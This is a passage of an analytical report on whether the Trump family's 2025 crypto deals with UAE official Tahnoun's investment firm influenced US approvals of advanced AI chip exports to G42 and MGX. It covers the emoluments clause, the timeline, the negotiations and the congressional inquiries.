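Critics argue that the stake violates the Constitution even if no one promised anything in return. The Foreign Emoluments Clause, which covers benefits "from any King, Prince, or foreign State", does not require proof of a bargain. *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, a November 2026 report by CREW, an ethics watchdog that has sued Trump under the clause, says the ban covers any profit, gain or advantage from a foreign government. According to CREW, the framers worried that personal gain could weaken a president's loyalty.

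On that broad reading, the $262.5 million is an obvious candidate for the ban. CREW estimates that Trump benefited from $13.6 million in foreign government payments during his first term, and this sale alone brought him about 19 times as much. A narrower reading would ban only gifts and payments for official services, not ordinary business. The price would then matter a great deal, because selling real shares is ordinary business only if the price is fair, and any excess would be a gift.

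It is also uncertain whether the money came from a foreign state. Aryam is an investment company, and the public does not know whether its funds belonged to Tahnoun, the government or, in part, his co-investors. Khanna sent his letter to the federal prosecutor in Delaware because one Aryam company is registered there. He pointed out that the clause also mentions princes, and Tahnoun is both a royal and a serving official. But a court could take "Prince" to mean a ruler, and Khanna wrote only that the clause "may speak directly" to the facts.

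Trump was not yet president on January 16, 2025, so a defender could argue that the clause did not bind him when his son signed or when Aryam made its first payment. That argument is weaker for the second payment, which Aryam made after the inauguration if the reported schedule is right. Trump's part of that payment would be about $131 million.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, said that the president has "no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". This responds to the charge that Trump negotiated the sale, but not to the constitutional argument. The emoluments clause concerns what an official accepts, and Trump can accept the proceeds of a deal he had no part in making.

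No court has settled these questions. CREW brought two lawsuits during Trump's first term and won rulings in two federal appeals courts. After he left office, the Supreme Court dismissed the cases as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, and did not rule on what the clause forbids. The Circle shareholder's lawsuit of October 2026 brings the Aryam purchase before a court, but the judge may never rule on the constitutional question if the shareholder cannot show that the deals harmed Circle. The case could also outlast Trump's presidency, as the earlier ones did.

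## The chip approvals and the evidence of a link

The accusation about chips, unlike the emoluments argument, depends on some link between the money and the government's decisions. Critics begin their case with the order of events.

| Date | Deals with World Liberty | Chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of the company | |
| March 12, 2025 | MGX and Binance announce their deal | |
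| March 18, 2025 | | Tahnoun visits the White House |
| March 25, 2025 | World Liberty announces USD1 | |
| May 1, 2025 | Zach Witkoff announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | |
| May 13, 2025 | | Commerce says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 15, 2025 | | Trump announces the framework: up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Mid-July 2025 | Second half of Aryam's payment falls due | |
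| September and October 2025 | | First licences of Trump's term, for American companies in the UAE |
| November 19, 2025 | | Commerce authorises up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 |
| May 2026 | | First Nvidia shipment under the new partnership arrives |
| July 10, 2026 | | Commerce gives G42 licence-free access and promises MGX favourable review |

The chip deal announced two weeks after the USD1 news was a preliminary framework, and G42 still needed a licence. The framework is often described as US approval of the chips. House Oversight Democrats (2026) made this mistake in February 2026, when they asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate Trump's "decision to approve the export of 500,000 advanced AI chips". By then G42 had permission to buy 35,000. The two-week gap still matters, because the framework set the quantities and Trump announced it himself.

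### Inside the negotiations

Most of what is known about the framework's origins comes from Lipton and colleagues, who conducted interviews and reviewed private correspondence. Many of their sources spoke anonymously, and the White House disputes parts of their story.

In March 2025 Tahnoun received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several technology executives at an Emirati compound near Washington. Trump also hosted him for dinner. Steve Witkoff sat next to Tahnoun, and G42's general counsel, Marty Edelman, sat at the end of the table. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson 2025) dates Tahnoun's White House visit to March 18, a week before World Liberty announced USD1.

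The administration was divided over his request. David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, wanted to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after a half-hour meeting with the right-wing activist Laura Loomer. The Times describes the firing as a turning point in the UAE's favor. But Loomer said she had opposed Feith partly because of his father's political views and that chips had nothing to do with it, which would make the benefit to the UAE a coincidence.

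With Feith gone, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became a key figure in the talks. He still worked at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Craft's early investors included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Tahnoun now oversees. Craft had also backed BitGo, the custodian of USD1's reserves. On March 31 the White House counsel gave Sacks an ethics waiver, allowing him to take part in decisions that might affect his holdings. The counsel reasoned that AI made up less than 2% of Sacks's personal investments and less than 1% of Craft's. That reasoning does not address the concern about Craft's Emirati investor, although Craft says the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of its funds.

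The White House replied that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal and joined the negotiations only in May. The Times reported that he was already arguing in meetings in late April that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, with appropriate safeguards.

In early May a new proposal raised the number of chips from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. Several officials wanted the UAE to first promise to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks answered that more demands could sink the deal and that the two governments could settle security guarantees later, and his position prevailed.

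Witkoff's role is the most disputed. Two people told the Times that he urged senior White House officials to complete the deal before Trump's trip to the Middle East. In text messages that the reporters read, a G42 executive praised Witkoff and wrote that a company official was seeking his help with the Commerce Department. A White House spokeswoman disputed that account of the messages and said Witkoff was "briefed" on the chip talks but "did not participate". A person briefed on Witkoff's December 2024 trip to the UAE told the Times that he met Tahnoun there, but the White House denies that they met.

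Whether Witkoff participated matters legally because the main federal conflict-of-interest statute, which exempts the president, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters that affect their own finances. Giving advice or recommendations counts as taking part. If Witkoff pressed his colleagues to close the deal while he still owned part of World Liberty, the White House's defence looks weak. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the chip deal directly and predictably affected his finances, and sending chips to G42 would not in itself earn World Liberty anything. A broader ethics rule on impartiality would be easier to apply, because it depends on whether a reasonable person would doubt the official's fairness, but breaking it is not a crime.

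Fiacc Larkin, the G42 executive, also became an adviser to World Liberty in January 2025, according to the Times. He did not respond to the newspaper. G42's spokesman did not address questions about him, but said the company had rigorous protocols on conflicts of interest. The Times does not report that Larkin carried messages about chips between the two companies, though he could have done so.

### The wait for licences

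Tahnoun's company, G42, did not get chips quickly. In July 2025 American officials were still deciding whether to allow direct sales to it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Middle East Eye summarised. G42 received none of the first licences, which went to American companies operating in the UAE. Oracle was among those companies, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg article. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's approval came in September.

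The US openly required the UAE to invest in the American economy in return for the chips. Under the framework, the UAE must invest a dollar in the US for every dollar's worth of chips it receives. An American official told Bloomberg that the US issued the first licences only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, about two and a half times its annual economic output.

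The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 on November 19, six months after the framework. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the same approval for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) noted that the announcement coincided with a US visit by the Saudi crown prince. That visit explains the date better than any event at World Liberty does.

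Humain also received its chips first. Arabian Business reported Humain's first delivery shortly before the new year, but The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) did not appear until May. "First" in that title must refer to the new partnership, because Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the UAE under Biden-era licences. By July, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

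### The July 2026 rule

The next decision, on July 10, 2026, was much more generous. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category for close partners, and gave the UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 licence-free access to chips. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld (2026) reported that American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI gained the same access in the UAE. The access for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.

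The rule promises favourable review to only one company, MGX, in a single sentence.

The official reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), were the UAE's military partnership with the US, its support for the American war against Iran and its promises of investment. Tahnoun and other Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner.

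Career staff at Commerce had warned against the change, according to five unnamed people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Just Security's analysts found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on China. They thought the administration probably wanted to revive stalled AI investments and reward a wartime supporter, and that the Trump family's financial ties to Tahnoun "may also have helped".

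### An agreed exchange

One explanation is that someone in Trump's circle promised Tahnoun chips in return for the deals. The money did come before the chip approvals, and Aryam's purchase stayed secret for a year. Lipton and colleagues found no evidence of an explicit offer, but they were writing before that purchase came to light.

The later decisions do not fit well with the idea that the investment simply bought the chip approvals. G42 did not get permission to buy any chips until ten months after Aryam signed the deal, and it was then approved for the same number as a Saudi company. The administration also turned down the UAE's request for a factory built by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Several senior officials refused to support the factory, and the final framework left it out. According to the Times's sources, Witkoff and Sacks both pushed for it at some point,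 although the White House denies that Witkoff attended a meeting about it.

None of this rules out a bargain. Officials who didn't know about a private promise could have delayed what was promised, and the promise might have covered chips but not a factory. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is also imperfect, because the Trump family has property deals there. Still, the case for an explicit exchange rests almost entirely on the order of events.

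### Influence without a bargain

The deals could also have affected the decisions without anyone proposing a trade. An official whose family has just profited from a foreign partner may trust that partner more and ask less of it. Trump denies having known about Aryam, but this could have happened even if he didn't, because the USD1 payment was already public when he announced the framework.

The dissenting officials were most disturbed by how little the White House asked of Tahnoun in return for so many chips. That is what one would expect if the deals had made the administration more lenient. But Sacks, who argued most openly against further demands, had a policy reason for doing so. The special treatment of MGX in July 2026 is harder to explain as a policy choice, and the Commerce Department gave no separate reason for it, though MGX may have been mentioned because it is a large AI investor.

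This kind of influence is hard to prove or disprove because it involves no agreement to find. The most useful evidence would be records showing who asked for the increase to 500,000 chips and who added the sentence about MGX.

### A policy with other motives

Sacks wanted data centres around the world to run on American chips. He argued that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy Chinese AI instead. Nvidia had wanted to sell to the UAE since the Biden years, and American cloud companies stood to gain from the new data centres. The end of the Diffusion Rule helped buyers in many countries, and the administration also licensed chip sales to Humain, a Gulf company with no known stake in World Liberty.

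The US government had also begun to reconsider Tahnoun before World Liberty existed. In 2023 the CIA assigned an officer to judge whether he could be trusted with advanced American AI technology, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*.

These motives explain why the US began selling chips to the Gulf in large numbers, but they explain the terms less well. Huawei, the Chinese rival that Sacks wanted to shut out, had offered customers in the UAE only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. Some Trump officials took this as a sign that Huawei could not compete. If they were right, the US could have asked for more. By July 2026 the UAE had also received an upgrade that Saudi Arabia had not. The war and Tahnoun's ties to the president's family are both plausible reasons for that, and the public evidence does not show how much each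 mattered.

### The Senate staff report

The Senate Banking Democrats made the fullest public case for a link in June 2026, when they listed ten actions by the Trump administration that benefited the UAE. Four concern chips or the security of chip exports: the end of the Diffusion Rule, the framework, G42's November authorisation and G42's role in a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. The others are the approval of G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras, a faster review process for foreign investors, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the dropped lawsuit against Binance, Zhao's pardon and MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's American business.

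The list is useful as a chronology but adds little new evidence. Most of the 62 endnotes cite news articles, and the staff cite no interviews or internal government records of their own. The report therefore does not independently confirm the Times and Journal investigations.

A list of only favourable decisions also cannot show favouritism. The staff omit the refused factory and the long wait for licences, and they do not compare the UAE with other countries. The Commerce statement they cite for G42's authorisation also authorised the same number of chips for Humain, which they leave out. The investor programme was open to other countries too, and their evidence for the State Department programme is an announcement by G42 itself. Their conclusion that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme is better supported. They published before the July rule, which would have been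 a stronger example than several of their ten.

### Questions from Congress

Democrats have asked for investigations since the Times article appeared. In September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked the State Department's inspector general to look into Sacks and Witkoff. Middle East Eye reported that the December reply did not commit to an investigation.

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reported that Warren called for Lutnick to testify after the July rule. On August 5 she sent him seven questions in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked what analysis the department had done of the security risks, whether other departments had objected, and why the UAE had joined Country Group A:5. She wrote that every other country in that group belongs to at least one international body that coordinates export controls. None of the seven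 questions was about contacts with World Liberty.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. He did not answer the question of whether Lutnick had, according to an August 19 letter to Lutnick from Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The letter asked Lutnick about such contacts and requested a reply by September 2.

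Lutnick could ignore all these letters because they came from members of the minority party, who could not issue subpoenas on their own. The majority in each chamber controls the committees, which can compel testimony and documents. The Congress elected in November 2026 does not meet until January 3, 2027. From then on, a Democratic majority in either chamber could subpoena the records that Warren and Kamlager-Dove requested. Kamlager-Dove has announced plans for when Democrats regain the House and she chairs a foreign affairs subcommittee, according to Capitol Releases. G42's licence-free access expires three months after the new Congress meets, so congressional committees could question officials before the department decides whether to extend that access.
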